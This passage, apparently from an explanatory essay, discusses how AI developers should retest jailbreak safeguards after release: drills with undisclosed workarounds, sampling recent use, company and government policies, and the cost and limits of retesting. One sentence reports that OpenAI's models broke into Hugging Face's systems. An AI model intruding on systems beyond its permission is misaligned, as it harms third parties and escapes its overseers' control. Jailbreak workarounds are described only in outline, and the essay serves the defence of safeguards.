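Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release to practice responding to new risks. A tester could use a new workaround without warning the staff who run the safeguards, then record when the staff notice it and when they fix it. Noticing the workaround may take longer than retraining the safeguard. Sangfor's automated system retrained its classifier within a day, but only after the company had identified the threat. The tester should then try variations of the workaround and count how many more harmless requests the new safeguard blocks. Without that count, a developer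 could score well by blocking everything that looked similar to the workaround, as partly happened with Fable 5's repaired classifier.

### What recent use can reveal

A test built from recent conversations stays close to what people now ask. OpenAI's deployment simulations use such conversations for forecasts, and the detectors in *JailbreaksOverTime* needed fresh prompts for weekly retraining. But a random sample may miss a new workaround until more people use it. If the model in the example receives 10 million requests a day, and 80 of them use the workaround on day 4, a sample of 100,000 has only a 55% chance of including even one. By day 14, a sample of the same size would include about 26.

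A developer could find the workaround sooner by examining accounts that its safeguards have already blocked. But that search misses people who were never blocked because the method they copied worked the first time, and it can't show how common the workaround is among all users. The developer still needs the random sample to estimate how often the system fails.

### What rules and policies require after release

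Nobody has established how often a developer should retest, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the best interval between checks as an open question. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the general case for testing repeatedly after release, because controlled tests beforehand can't reproduce the variety of real use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and documents problems rather than setting requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories, which cover whether a system still works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules and benefits society.

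OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. It also monitors models after release and investigates safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that the company must reassess its model reports at least every six months, and revise them if a model's capabilities change or new integrations increase the risk. According to Blockport, the framework also gets a formal review at least once a year.

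Six months is far too long to catch a workaround whose use doubles every two days, but it may suit slower changes, such as the arrival of a new group of users. A developer could also reassess a report without rerunning any tests. The two events that Blockport describes concern what a model can do and what it is connected to, but users can learn a workaround without either changing.

Developers could account for user learning under the requirement to document when a justification may fail, if they wrote specific conditions. For example, a developer could commit to retesting when a universal jailbreak becomes public, or when blocked users become twice as likely to get an answer on their next attempt. The second condition would sometimes be met because harmless users had learned to explain their requests, but even then the old test would no longer describe how people use the model.

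OpenAI's policy *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets requirements for each stage of a model's development. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model in their work and another before public release. Outside parties also test the most capable models' protections against misuse. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that after release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse and can combine evidence from several accounts. Neither article mentions a fixed date for retesting a released model. Monitoring for misuse may reveal a workaround sooner than a scheduled test would, but only if the workaround's users leave recognizable signs.

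Other companies' policies often do schedule evaluations, including some after release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers need to schedule tests of their safeguards as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, because users can learn to reach a capability that the model had all along.

Outsiders may soon be better able to check whether developers' safety tests allow for users who learn. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations, including METR, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

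### Objections to frequent retesting

Repeated testing is expensive. The consultancy iason, summarizing the NIST report, lists financial cost, privacy and a shortage of expertise among the obstacles to monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing use. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the monitoring isn't only for catching users. Anthropic's newer classifiers show that monitoring can take much less computing. A developer can also run automated tests every day and save skilled testers for the failures that would do the most harm.

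Privacy is a harder problem for tests drawn from recent use, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. A developer can remove names or have a model write similar requests, but the rewritten versions may lose the wording that got past the safeguard. Some users and businesses also don't let the developer keep or use their data. Adaptive testers don't need users' conversations, so a developer can rely on them more where it keeps little data.

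Frequent retesting can also lead a developer to build safeguards that recognize only known attacks. GPT-3.5 had this problem in late 2023, when it blocked well-known jailbreaks but sometimes missed slightly altered versions. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by training on the testers' attempts only through the normal patching process. A developer could also reserve some newly discovered workarounds for testing, but that would leave known gaps open. A reasonable compromise is to train on some variations of a workaround and test on others.

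Retesting helps least with models whose weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifiers, and that the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. The results of a later test may help warn others about the model, but nobody can recall it. The most important tests therefore have to come before release and measure what the model can do without any safeguards. The institute reports early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills, although it is unclear how well this works in practice.

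Open models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards remain useful. The institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best hosted ones in performance in late 2025. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, jailbreaking the hosted one adds little to what a user can do, a point built into the proposed severity scale. So the developer has most reason to retest safeguards on abilities that open models still lack.
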